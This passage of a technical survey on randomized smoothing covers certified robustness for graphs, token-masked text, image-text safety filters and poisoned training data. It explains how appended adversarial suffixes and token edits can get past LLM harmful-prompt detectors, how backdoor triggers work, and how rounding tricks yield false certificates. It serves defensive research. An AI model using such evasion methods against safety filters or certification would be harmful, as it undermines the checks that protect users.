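Changes to links were harder to certify than changes to attributes, and added links were the hardest. Most papers have few links, so a handful of false ones to papers on another subject can outweigh the real ones. Of the three models tested, a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, was the most robust to changed attributes. APPNP, which spreads predictions along links much like PageRank, was the most robust to changed links. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the three was really robust, especially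 to changed links.

The noise did little harm to accuracy. Attribute noise even improved it, probably because randomly removing attributes works like dropout, a common training technique. Certifying all the test papers took less than 25 minutes, most of it spent estimating votes from a million noisy copies.

A certificate can also cover links and attributes together, with separate flip rates for each. Each joint region pairs a region for the links with a region for the attributes. Because the two kinds of noise are independent, the joint region's probabilities and likelihood ratio are the products of those for the two regions. Bojchevski and colleagues set p₊ to 0.00002 here, which adds about 160 random links instead of 79,000. The resulting certificates were slightly weaker than those for either kind of change alone.

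### Hiding pixels instead of changing them

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, avoid region counting almost entirely. Their noise keeps k randomly chosen pixels out of d and replaces all the others with a blank. If the adversary has changed r pixels and none of them is among the k, then x and x′ produce the same picture. The chance that at least one changed pixel remains visible is

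Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k)/C(d, k),

and no label's vote can change by more than Δ. The prediction is certified if p − Δ exceeds one half.

For MNIST, with k = 45 of 784 pixels, eight changed pixels give Δ ≈ 0.378, so the vote must exceed 0.878. With twelve changed pixels, Δ exceeds one half, so even a unanimous vote is not enough. The classifier labelled about 97% of test digits correctly with k = 45 and about 32% with k = 5.

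The likelihood ratio is infinite for a copy of x that shows a changed pixel and 1 for a copy that shows none, the same pattern as for uniform noise on a cube. Greedy labelling therefore gives ρ(p) = p − Δ whenever p is at least Δ. This simple formula is the exact minimum for this noise, although Bojchevski and colleagues describe ablation as giving up tightness for speed.

Levine and Feizi report a median certified radius of 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet, compared with 4 and 1 for Lee and colleagues. The ImageNet figures understate the difference in protection, because Levine and Feizi count a colour pixel once even if all three of its values change, whereas Lee and colleagues count each value separately. Both certificates are exact for their own noise, so the advantage must come from the votes and the noise rather than from a better proof. One plausible reason is that the network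 can recognise blank pixels and ignore them, whereas a randomly altered pixel looks like any other. Levine and Feizi made blanks distinct from every grey value by encoding a grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a blank as (0, 0).

The advantage did not carry over to sparse data. On the Cora-ML attributes, ablation that kept a fifth of the entries gave an average certified radius of 2.01, about the same as flipping each bit with probability 0.1.

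### Noise on a random part of the input

Ablation protects against any change to a few pixels but discards most of the picture, while ordinary noise disturbs every pixel even if the adversary can change only a few. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt et al., 2023) combines the two. It selects each pixel, or each node of a graph, with probability s, adds noise only to the selected ones, and includes a list of them with the noisy copy.

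Suppose the adversary changes r pixels. With probability Δ = 1 − s^r, at least one of them escapes selection and appears unaltered, marked as free of noise. Such a copy of x has an infinite ratio, as in ablation. In the remaining cases, all the changed pixels carry noise, and an existing certificate ρ₀ for that noise applies to them:

ρ(p) = s^r · ρ₀((p − Δ)/s^r).

Setting s = 1 gives the original certificate. If the noise blanks out the selected pixels, ρ₀ leaves its input unchanged and the formula becomes p − Δ, as in ablation.

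With s = 0.85 and three changed pixels, Δ is about 0.386. A vote of 0.95 then enters the Gaussian formula as 0.919, and the result must exceed 0.814 for ρ(p) to exceed one half. This certifies changes of total ℓ2 length up to about 0.50σ, far less than the 1.64σ that full Gaussian noise would certify for the same vote. The scheme helps only if leaving some pixels clean raises the vote or allows a larger σ. It helped in experiments by Scholten and colleagues against two adversaries, one who deletes up to 40 attribute bits of one Cora-ML paper and another who changes three pixels of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.35 in total. In both cases, some settings gave better combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy than either full noise or ablation.

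### Discrete and graph certificates in 2026

The sparsity-aware certificate of 2020 is still used to measure robustness. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) applies it to Cora to compare a standard graph convolutional network with a modified one called GCORN. GCORN had higher certified accuracy against attribute changes at every radius. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) computes smoothing certificates for graph networks that use large language models, after an attack has altered the graph's links. It draws 10,000 noisy copies at 95% confidence, so even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of only about 0.9997. The million copies that Bojchevski and colleagues drew can give a bound above 0.99999, which allows larger radii.

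*Certified Circuits* (2026) applies smoothing to a dataset instead of a single input. To explain a network's behaviour, researchers often use a set of examples to identify the components responsible, which together are called a circuit. Smoothing this procedure guarantees that a limited number of edits to the examples will not change its decision to keep or drop a component.

Sparsity also weakens graph certificates that don't use smoothing. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) divides the training graph's links among several partitions to protect against tampering. Each partition then has too few links or labels to train a good classifier, and the resulting guarantees against altered links can be vacuous. To address this, the paper proposes adding predicted labels and synthetic links to the partitions.

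## From one perturbed input to a sampled guarantee for a whole neighbourhood

Greedy labelling gives ρ(p) for one perturbed input and a known vote probability p. A usable certificate has to cover every perturbed input within some radius and work with an estimate of p.

### One pair of inputs stands for all the others

Lee and colleagues use the term "regional certificate" for a certificate that covers every x′ within distance r of x. For symmetric noise, most of the checks it requires are the same calculation.

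Take x = 10110 and x′ = 00111, which differ in the first and last bits. If we swap the names 0 and 1 at every position where x has a one, x becomes 00000 and x′ becomes 10001. Reordering the positions then turns x′ into 11000. When every bit flips independently with the same probability, renaming and reordering don't change any outcome's clean or perturbed probability, so the ratio regions keep their probabilities and ρ(p) stays the same. Lee and colleagues state in Lemma 4 that, for any number of possible values per coordinate, all pairs that differ in r coordinates have the same ρ(p) as a vector of zeros paired with a vector of r ones followed by zeros.

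ρ(p) is a minimum over all classifiers, and renaming the outcomes only turns each classifier into another one. The real base classifier therefore doesn't need to have this symmetry, and its vote may well differ between two perturbed inputs at the same distance.

Gaussian noise allows the same simplification through rotation. Its density depends only on the distance from the centre, so we can shift x to the origin and rotate the space until the perturbation points along the first axis. Every x′ at ℓ2 distance r then becomes the point (r, 0, …, 0).

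This leaves one calculation for each distance, and only the largest distance matters. For Gaussian noise, ρ(p) falls as the perturbation gets longer. For independent flips, the worst-case classifier for r changed coordinates assigns labels using only those coordinates, because the likelihood ratio depends only on them. Changing one more coordinate leaves this classifier's vote for A the same, so the minimum for r + 1 changes cannot be higher than the minimum for r.

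The Gaussian certificate covers only distances strictly below its radius, whereas a radius that counts changed coordinates is included in its own guarantee.

### When the noise is not symmetric

When ones and zeros have different flip rates, the symmetry is only partial, because deletions and additions are no longer interchangeable. An adversary allowed any two changes can delete two bits, add two, or do one of each. With the earlier flip rates (0.01 for zeros and 0.6 for ones), the threshold probabilities are 0.816 for two deletions, 0.89 for one of each and 0.986 for two additions. The certificate has to use the largest, 0.986, to cover all three cases.

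When Gaussian noise has a different standard deviation in each coordinate, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation makes the noise symmetric but stretches the adversary's ball into an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's furthest point from the centre lies along the coordinate with the least noise, so the ℓ2 radius is that coordinate's standard deviation times Φ⁻¹(p).

In each of these cases, a proof establishes which x′ is worst. Testing randomly chosen perturbed inputs would not be enough because, like a failed attack, it could miss the worst one. If the noise varies with the input, the comparison is even harder.

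### The CERTIFY procedure

Cohen and colleagues turned the Gaussian radius into a procedure called CERTIFY. It has four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on n₀ noisy copies of x and take the most common label, A, as a guess.
2. Run it on n fresh noisy copies and count how many receive label A. Call this number k.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p from k and n, with error probability α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A with the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise abstain.

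They used n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. For other kinds of noise, only the last step changes, because it needs a different formula or table of thresholds.

The usual lower bound, due to Clopper and Pearson, is the value of p at which the probability of k or more votes for A out of n is exactly α. If the true p were any smaller, this probability would be below α. For instance, 990 votes out of 1,000 give a lower bound of about 0.976 when α = 0.001.

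The lower bound can safely replace p because ρ never decreases as p rises. Sampling error can invalidate the certificate only if the bound exceeds p. Otherwise, the certificate holds for every x′ in the neighbourhood at once, so we don't need to allow for a separate chance of error at each one.

The guess needs its own sample because the confidence bound is valid only for a label chosen in advance. Suppose two labels each have half of the true vote. For either one, the bound wrongly exceeds one half with probability at most 0.1%. If the program picked the winner and computed its bound from the same votes, an overestimate for either label could produce a false certificate, and the limit on the error would rise to 0.2%. With fresh copies, the limit stays at 0.1%. A hundred copies are enough for the guess because a wrong label will usually get less than half of the fresh votes, and the program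 will then abstain.

With probability at least 1 − α, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a label and radius that are correct for the smoothed classifier. This guarantee applies to each input separately, so α = 0.001 allows up to ten false certificates on average over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their results "approximate" certified accuracy. They also give a correction that turns this figure into a lower bound with a stated confidence, and found that the correction made a negligible difference when α was small.

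The calculation also assumes that the base classifier's answers are independent. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a program that returns one label for its first million calls and another afterwards, which would make its certificates worthless.

### The ceiling on a sampled radius

Suppose the base classifier returns A for every input. The true vote is 1 and the true radius is infinite, but a finite sample cannot show this. If all n copies receive label A, the lower bound p satisfies pⁿ = α, so p = α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, p is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81. No image can therefore receive a Gaussian radius above about 3.81σ with this n and α.

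The table gives the certified radius, in multiples of σ, for different numbers of copies at α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | 99% labelled A | All labelled A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.98 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 2.21 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 2.29 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.31 | 4.35 |
| Unlimited | 2.33 | no limit |

When 99% of the copies receive label A, a sample of 10,000 copies gives 95% of the radius that an unlimited sample would give. The shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so using ten times as many copies reduces it by a factor of about three. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies this shortfall by combining a normal approximation to the lower bound with a simple approximation to Φ⁻¹.

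When every copy gets the same label, the certified radius grows much more slowly with the number of copies. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ needs roughly 10⁵ copies, and their formula gives about 218,000. Raising the confidence level has a comparatively small effect. With 100,000 copies, lowering α from 0.001 to 0.0001 reduces the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.74σ.

On Cohen and colleagues' graphics card, certifying one image with 100,000 copies took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. At that speed, using a million copies of one ImageNet image would take about 18 minutes and raise the ceiling by 14%.

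### The ideal classifier and the one that answers

A certificate describes the ideal smoothed classifier, whose vote is an exact probability. Nobody can compute that probability exactly for a neural network, so a deployed system draws a limited number of noisy copies of the input each time it answers, and its answer can differ from the ideal one.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this in a second procedure, PREDICT. It draws n noisy copies, counts the votes for the two most common labels, and computes the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven. If that probability is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading label, and otherwise it abstains. With 100 copies, two labels and α = 0.001, the split has to be at least 67 to 33. The probability that PREDICT returns a label other than the ideal classifier's is at most α.

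PREDICT takes much less compute than CERTIFY because it only has to identify the top class. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies and was right 65% of the time. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

These abstention rates are for ordinary images. Just inside the certified radius, an adversary may be able to push the vote for A down to barely more than half. The ideal classifier still returns A there, but PREDICT will almost always abstain. The certificate protects against wrong answers, but an adversary can still make PREDICT abstain.

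Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A keeps a margin. For Gaussian noise, the worst-case vote stays above a chosen level v at every distance below σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(v)). With p = 0.99, the radius for v = 0.75 is 1.65σ, compared with the ordinary radius of 2.33σ. At a vote of 0.75, PREDICT returns A about 97% of the time with 100 copies.

A deployed system must also draw fresh noise for each query, so that the adversary cannot tailor a perturbation to the noisy copies used in the vote. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* states this assumption. It also notes that the input a deployed system receives may already be perturbed, so the certificate around that input must cover the original. This makes no difference when the distance is symmetric, but if the adversary can only insert items, the system needs a certificate against deletions.

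### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the sum of a pixel value and its noise to the nearest number it can store. Some of these stored numbers can arise from one pixel value but not from another.

Voráček and Hein showed that this can destroy the overlap that the ratio argument needs. The effect is slight for a single pixel but builds up over thousands. For a CIFAR-10 image with enough non-black values, they could find a version that differs by at most 2/255 in any value, yet a noisy copy of the original has at most about a 2 in 10 million chance of being one that the altered image could also produce. Nearly all outcomes then have an infinite likelihood ratio. The true ρ(p) is close to zero for almost every p, although the Gaussian formula still gives a large radius.

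Voráček and Hein showed that the danger is real by building a base classifier that exploits the rounding. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around a point, but the smoothed classifier gave a different label to another point about 0.8 away. A dishonest supplier could use such a construction to obtain excellent certificates on a known test set. Voráček and Hein found no sign of the problem in the ordinary trained networks they tested, but that does not prove that those networks' certificates are sound.

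Their remedy is to round every noisy pixel value to a fixed grid before the network receives it. Rounding then counts as part of the base classifier, so the Gaussian radius still applies. The program draws each rounded value directly from a discrete distribution instead of adding noise and rounding the sum. It computes the distribution's probabilities precisely enough to bound the remaining error. For the constructed classifier, the certified radius falls to 0.6, which no longer reaches the contrary point.

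The corrected method adds almost no running time for images, whose values already lie on a grid. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, and certified accuracies were nearly identical. This speed depends on using the same noise samples for the whole test set. With new noise for every image, the time rose to 31.7 seconds. Sharing the samples keeps each certificate valid, but errors on different images are no longer independent.

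*Getting a-Round Guarantees* shows that rounding errors in calculating the radius itself can make the reported radius larger than the true one. The paper reports an attack that changes labels inside the computed radii of linear classifiers and of networks checked by other verification tools. Subtracting a small safety margin does not guarantee a correct radius, because the rounding error depends on the data and the model, and ranged from 10⁻¹³ to 10³ in the paper's tests. The paper instead proposes interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounds them outwards at every step, and reports the lower limit of the radius. On random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

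The same paper reports successful attacks on up to 21% of MNIST images for smoothed classifiers, a result that Voráček and Hein could not reproduce. They suspect that the attack counted a simple majority among sampled copies as the smoothed classifier's answer. Such a majority can change by chance when the true vote is close to one half, so an attack that tries many candidates will eventually find a sample in which it does. To refute a certificate, the attacker must show with high confidence that the ideal vote has changed. Whatever explains that result, the constructed classifier shows that the standard procedure can issue false certificates.

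### Drawing fewer copies

Certifying one input typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. *RRISE* (2026) lists several ways to reduce this number while keeping the sampled guarantee.

One way to reduce sampling is to stop as soon as the estimate is good enough. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound does not allow this because it assumes a sample size fixed in advance, and a program that checks after every batch has many chances to stop on a lucky run. Confidence sequences allow early stopping because their bounds hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. Another way is to use fewer samples for easy inputs and more for ambiguous ones. A third is to reuse much of the information from certifying one network when certifying a slightly modified version. All three reduce the average computation, but they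 still run the network on many noisy copies of each new input.

### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* goes further and replaces the test on most inputs with a single-run proxy. The proxy adds noise to the input once and approves the prediction if the network's score for the label exceeds a threshold. The guarantee comes from how the method chooses the threshold, because a high score on one noisy copy proves nothing about that input.

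The method first runs the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled clean inputs. No perturbation can flip the prediction for an input that passes, so only inputs that fail can lead to a false approval, where the proxy approves an input whose prediction a perturbation has changed. The method then sets the threshold so that the proxy rarely approves noisy copies of the inputs that failed.

This rate must also stay low after perturbation, and the ratio argument limits how far an adversary can raise it. Suppose the permitted false-approval rate is 5% and the noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.5. To allow for perturbations up to r = 0.14, the rate on clean calibration inputs must be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or 2.7%. For r = 0.75 the limit is 0.08%. The calculation counts one extra false approval as a precaution, so meeting that limit takes about 1,200 calibration inputs even if the proxy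 makes no mistakes. The experiments used 200 to 500, so the basic version gives no results at that radius. A variant that estimates the proxy's approval rate from 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image does give results there. Using a vision transformer (a more recent type of image network), this variant approved 38.9% of ImageNet images, compared with 59.8% for the full certificate.

The table compares the methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 at r = 0.14. The fallback version runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input.

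| Method | Images approved | Network runs per image, including the label |
|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing certificate | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy with fallback | 72.4% | 829 |

The paper reports a 1,950-fold reduction in computation for the certification step, but the system still runs the network 50 times to choose the label, so the overall reduction is about 39-fold. The fallback version approves more images than the full certificate because it includes some, 2.3% of all images, that the proxy accepted and the full certificate would have rejected. Some of these may still be robust. At r = 0.5, the proxy alone approved 29.0% of images, compared with 54.7% for the full certificate.

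The proxy gives a weaker kind of guarantee than ordinary smoothing. With ordinary smoothing, the 0.1% chance of error comes from the sampling and applies to any input, however unusual. The proxy's 5% is an average over future inputs that resemble the calibration set. It is also a share of all inputs, not of approved ones, so if the proxy approves 56% of inputs, a false-approval rate of 5% would mean that about one approval in eleven is false.

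The rate in a rare class can also be much higher than the average, and the average no longer applies if the distribution of clean inputs changes after calibration. An adversary may perturb each input in the worst way within the radius, but must not control which clean inputs arrive. Even when these conditions hold, the rate for one calibration set can exceed the target, as it did for the vision transformer at radius zero, with a measured rate of 5.8%. The paper recommends the method for tasks that can tolerate occasional errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs should get the full certificate.

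## Text, mixed inputs and poisoned training data

Greedy labelling needs only two known distributions, the one the noise produces from the clean input and the one it produces from the perturbed input. The input can be a sentence, a captioned picture or an entire training set. These cases differ in how the outcomes divide into ratio regions and how much the two distributions overlap.

### Masking and replacing tokens

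A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often with tens of thousands of entries. Chen and colleagues analyse two kinds of noise, both of which alter each token independently with probability β. Masking replaces the token with a blank, while random replacement swaps it for a different token drawn uniformly from the rest of the vocabulary.

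Masking works like the blanked-out pixels of Levine and Feizi. If x and x′ differ in d tokens, a noisy copy of x has likelihood ratio 1 when all d are hidden, which happens with probability β^d, and an infinite ratio otherwise. Therefore

ρ(p) = p − (1 − β^d)

when p is at least 1 − β^d, and zero otherwise. Chen and colleagues point out that replacing words with random synonyms from fixed groups also produces this pattern.

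Random replacement of tokens is the same noise that Lee and colleagues used for pixels, but a token has many more possible values than a pixel. The regions below are for one changed token, a vocabulary of 50,000 and β = 0.25.

| Token in the noisy copy | Clean probability | Perturbed probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one in x | 0.75 | 0.000005 | about 150,000 |
| Any other | 0.249995 | 0.249995 | 1 |
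| The one in x′ | 0.000005 | 0.75 | about 1/150,000 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same p and β, replacement never certifies a smaller radius than masking, and that the two agree as the vocabulary grows without limit. In the table, the two differ meaningfully only in the last row, and only when the vote is almost unanimous. In that row, replacement passes the one-half test only if the vote is above 0.9999967. Even if a million noisy copies all receive the same label, they establish only that the vote is at least 0.9999954, at the paper's 99% confidence level. Masking cannot pass the test because the overlap is only 0.25.

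### Certifying a detector instead of an output

Certifying a chatbot's answers directly can give a guarantee too weak to be useful. The program would run the chatbot on noisy copies of a prompt, have a judge decide whether each answer is safe, and treat "safe" as label A. With masking at β = 0.25 and two changed tokens, the guaranteed share of safe answers is at most 0.25², or about 6%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may give no practical bound for outputs. They also consider certifying that the answer does not begin with "sure", the opening that many attacks aim for, but an attack could aim for a different opening.

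A detector of harmful prompts is easier to certify because its designer can lower the share of votes needed to flag a prompt. The base classifier is a language model told to answer only "safe" or "unsafe", and label A is "unsafe". If noisy copies of harmless requests almost never receive this label, even a very small share of "unsafe" votes is a sign of harm. Chen and colleagues therefore lower the threshold from one half to 0.000046, or about one noisy copy in 22,000, for β = 0.1. This threshold comes from a test on harmless requests from MT-Bench, a set of questions for evaluating chatbots. If none of 100,000 noisy copies is labelled "unsafe", the true rate is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence.

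With masking, a certificate against d changed tokens now requires p to exceed 1 − 0.1^d + 0.000046. That is about 0.90005 for one token, 0.99005 for two, 0.99905 for three and 0.99995 for four. For five tokens, the overlap is 0.00001, which is below the flagging threshold, so even a unanimous vote is not enough.

Chen and colleagues tested detectors on AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful strings and requests. They used a text diffusion model to reconstruct the original wording of each noisy copy before passing it to the detector, much as a denoiser is used for images. The table shows the average number of changed tokens certified at β = 0.1.

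| Detector | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Estimated ceiling | 2.12 | 2.12 |

The theorem for random word replacement is stronger than the one for masking, but masking did better for both Llama models. A mask shows the model that restores the text which words are missing, whereas with random replacement that model can't be certain which words were changed.

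The noise can also be confined to the end of the prompt to protect against an adversary who appends a suffix. Chen and colleagues added 50 arbitrary tokens after each request and randomised only those tokens, with β = 0.25. The average certified suffix length was 6.41 tokens with random replacement and 6.57 with masking. The 6.41 figure is attributed to GPT-4o in the abstract but to Llama-3-8B in the results.

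The paper's flagging threshold of 0.00046 for β = 0.25 also seems inconsistent with these results. Because 0.25⁶ is only about 0.00024, masking could certify at most five tokens at that threshold. An average of 6.57 requires a lower one. The threshold used for β = 0.1 would allow up to seven tokens at β = 0.25.

### What so small a radius protects

The ceiling of 2.12 in the table comes from counting the words that make a request harmful. Changing "bomb" to "cake" in "how to make a bomb" makes the request harmless, so a detector that judges both versions correctly has a certified radius of zero on the original request. GPT-4o's 2.02 is therefore close to the most that any accurate detector could achieve on short requests.

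For longer prompts, the certificate becomes the limiting factor. Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, which raised the estimated ceiling to 14.6 changed tokens. The average certified radius for Llama-3-8B with masking was only 3.88 at β = 0.1 and 6.84 at β = 0.25. With a flagging threshold of 0.000046, the overlap allows at most four changed tokens at β = 0.1 and seven at β = 0.25.

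A radius of two tokens protects against a misspelling or a couple of substituted words, but not against a paraphrase. Inserting a single word can also exceed the radius, because every later token may move by one position and count as a change. The suffix certificate is also short compared with the 20 tokens that Chen and colleagues describe as the usual length in practice. More noise extends it to 11.47 tokens at β = 0.5 and to any length at β = 1. But at β = 1 the noise erases everything after the request, so the detector would flag a harmful request even if the user had added "do not answer this question".

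The low flagging threshold also makes deployment difficult. At the edge of the certified radius, the certificate may guarantee only that one noisy copy in 22,000 is labelled "unsafe". At that rate, a system that checks a single copy will almost always miss the unsafe prompt. Checking 100,000 copies gives a 99% chance of at least one alarm, but requires 100,000 model runs for every prompt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the small threshold limits practical use.

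### Inputs with text and an image

A safety filter may have to judge a text and an image together, and an adversary can alter both. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, published in 2026, randomises the text by replacing tokens and adds independent Gaussian noise to the image.

The likelihood ratio of a noisy text-image pair is the product of the text's ratio and the image's ratio, as with links and attributes in a graph. Greedy labelling has to rank whole pairs by this product, because ranking texts and images separately would miss pairs in which a high text ratio makes up for a low image ratio.

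Suppose the text part is a single bit that the noise flips with probability 0.2, and the adversary changes it. The likelihood ratio is then 4 or 1/4. The adversary also shifts the image by half a standard deviation of the noise, and the vote at the clean input is 0.9. Changing only the text could lower the vote to 0.60, and changing only the image could lower it to 0.78, so each change passes the one-half test separately. Together they can lower the vote to 0.447, so certifying each change separately does not certify the combination.

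To find the joint minimum, let r be the ℓ2 length of the image perturbation and s the position of the noisy image along it. For a noisy text z with ratio η(z), the worst-case classifier returns A when

s ≤ c + (σ²/r) ln η(z).

So the boundary is still flat for each text, but it lies further out for texts with a higher ratio. The number c is the same for all texts. Writing a(z) and b(z) for the clean and perturbed probabilities of z, we choose c so that

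Σ a(z) Φ((c + (σ²/r) ln η(z))/σ) = p,

and then

ρ(p) = Σ b(z) Φ((c + (σ²/r) ln η(z) − r)/σ).

In the example with σ = 1, the boundary is at 5.5 for the unflipped bit and at 0 for the flipped one. The worst-case classifier therefore returns A for practically every image when the bit is unflipped and for half of them when it is flipped, which would be impossible with a single boundary for the image.

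The left-hand side of the first equation rises continuously with c, so exactly one value of c gives p. The Gaussian part removes the ties that occur with discrete noise alone, so no region has to be split. The paper also proves that ρ(p) never rises as the image perturbation gets longer, so it is enough to check the largest permitted r.

Applying the text certificate first and then the image certificate to the vote that remains is simpler and still valid, but gives a weaker bound. At p = 0.92, the two-step bound is 0.487, just too low to certify the prediction, while the joint calculation gives 0.522, which is high enough.

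The main experiment used LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels content as safe or unsafe, on 400 memes whose text and image were each safe alone but unsafe together. The adversary could append tokens to the text and alter the image within an ℓ2 radius. The averages below cover 100 examples for which at least one method gave a non-trivial certificate.

| Noise | Image radius | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
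| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The two figures in the last row do not hold at the same time. The image radius of 3.76 is for one appended token, and the average radius at the largest certified suffix was 3.21. When the adversary could change any token in the prompt, the hybrid certificate covered only 0.33 tokens on average, compared with 1.02 for text noise alone.

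These figures also depend on the flagging threshold of 0.000046. For image noise with σ = 1, that threshold adds 3.91 to the ordinary Gaussian radius, so a filter that labelled half of the noisy copies "unsafe" would have a radius of 3.91 instead of zero. The experiments used 10,000 noisy copies per certificate. If the true share of "unsafe" labels were equal to the threshold, a deployed filter that drew the same number of copies would label at least one of them "unsafe" only 37% of the time.

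Of 1,680 samples from another dataset, MM-SafetyBench, only 7.5% were unsafe solely because of the combination of image and text, which suggests that few harmful inputs are of this kind. Certifying one example took about 500 seconds on a high-end graphics card, compared with 156 seconds for image noise alone, because the program has to check several text budgets.

The same formula works for tables that mix numbers with categories. On census records, a linear classifier kept certified accuracy above 30% for numerical changes up to an ℓ2 length of 1.9 when the categories were fixed. When the adversary could also change two categories, the certificates stopped at a length of 0.75.

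### The training set as the noisy input

An adversary can also poison the training data, for instance by publishing mislabelled pictures that a developer later collects. To certify against this, a program makes many noisy versions of the training set, trains a classifier on each, and takes their majority label for a given test input. The base classifier is now the whole procedure of training on a dataset and then classifying that test input. The ratio argument depends only on this procedure's votes, so it holds however complicated the training is.

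A certificate then guarantees that the test input would get the same label if up to r training examples were different. If an adversary has already poisoned the training data, the label is therefore the same as the clean data would have given, provided the clean and poisoned versions differ in at most r examples.

Each noisy copy of the training data requires a full training run, although the same trained classifiers can vote on many test inputs. If a thousand classifiers all agree on an input's label, that label's true vote share is at least about 0.993, with 99.9% confidence.

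In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) studied an adversary who changes only training labels. With two classes, the labels form a string of bits and the noise flips each bit independently, so the bit-flip thresholds apply to a training set of any size. If the noise flips each label with probability 0.4, a vote above 0.893 certifies the prediction against ten changed labels. This much noise would make most single inputs unreadable, but a classifier trained on thousands of examples can average out much of it.

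Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided repeated training by using least-squares regression as the classifier. Its score for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights do not depend on those labels. When the labels are flipped at random, the score is a sum of independent terms, and a standard tail inequality gives a lower bound on p. This bound requires no sampling, so it has no sampling error. The method requires a linear classifier, though its input features can come from a neural network trained without those labels.

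### Altered examples and hidden triggers

Label noise does not help if the adversary can rewrite whole examples. Bagging is one defence against such an adversary. It trains each classifier on a small random sample of the data, called a bag, and most bags contain few or no poisoned examples. Jia, Cao and Gong (2021) derived a tight certificate for bagging in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*.

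Suppose the adversary has altered 300 of 60,000 training examples, and each bag consists of 100 random draws with replacement. A bag contains none of the altered examples with probability 0.606. Such a bag has ratio 1, and every other bag has an infinite ratio. As with masking, the vote can fall by at most 1 − 0.606 = 0.394, so a vote above 0.894 certifies the prediction.

Bagging alone cannot protect against a backdoor attack, in which the adversary plants a pattern, called a trigger, in some training examples so that the classifier learns to associate it with a chosen label, and later adds the trigger to a test input. If the test input receives no noise, its clean and altered versions never produce the same outcome, so every likelihood ratio is zero or infinite.

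*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines bagging with random changes to training features and labels. To defend against backdoors, it also randomly changes the test input. These changes can make an altered example match the original by chance, so the distributions of bags drawn from the clean and poisoned training sets overlap even when a bag contains poisoned data.

BagFlip groups outcomes into regions by the number of altered examples in the bag and by how much more closely the noisy values match the clean versions than the poisoned ones. For a given bag, unaltered values cancel out of the likelihood ratio. If the values are bits that flip with probability 0.2, each altered bit that matches its clean version multiplies the ratio by 4, and each one that matches its poisoned version divides it by 4. Once these matches are counted, the number of altered examples in the bag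 does not change the ratio, but it is needed to compute each region's probability.

Continuing with 300 altered examples, suppose the adversary changes one bit in each. The table gives the vote needed for a certificate.

| Adversary's changes | Bagging alone | Bagging with flips |
|---|---|---|
| One bit in each of 300 training examples | 0.894 | 0.739 |
| The same, and one bit in the test input | impossible | 0.923 |

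Flipping a fifth of the bits in the 100 training examples lowers the thresholds, but it also makes the classifier less accurate, so its vote for the right label is likely to be lower too.

Real examples have hundreds or thousands of features, and a bag may contain many altered examples, so computing every region's probability takes too long. BagFlip uses a relaxed form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It leaves out regions whose total clean probability δ is very small and applies greedy labelling to the rest with p − δ in place of p. The certificate remains valid because the omitted regions can contribute at most δ to the clean vote for A, so the rest must contribute at least p − δ. In the example without a trigger, leaving out all bags with four or more altered examples gives δ = 0.0017 and raises the threshold only from 0.7392 to 0.7396.

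### Backdoor certificates from 2026

BagFlip's regions and counting method are specific to discrete noise. Two papers from 2026 offer more general ways to combine noise in training with noise on the test input.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026) analyses the randomised training of a model separately from the model's classification of a noisy copy of the test input. For each stage, the paper computes a curve called a privacy profile, which gives the largest amount by which an event's clean probability can exceed a chosen multiple of its perturbed probability. It then combines the two curves into one using numerical tools from differential privacy.

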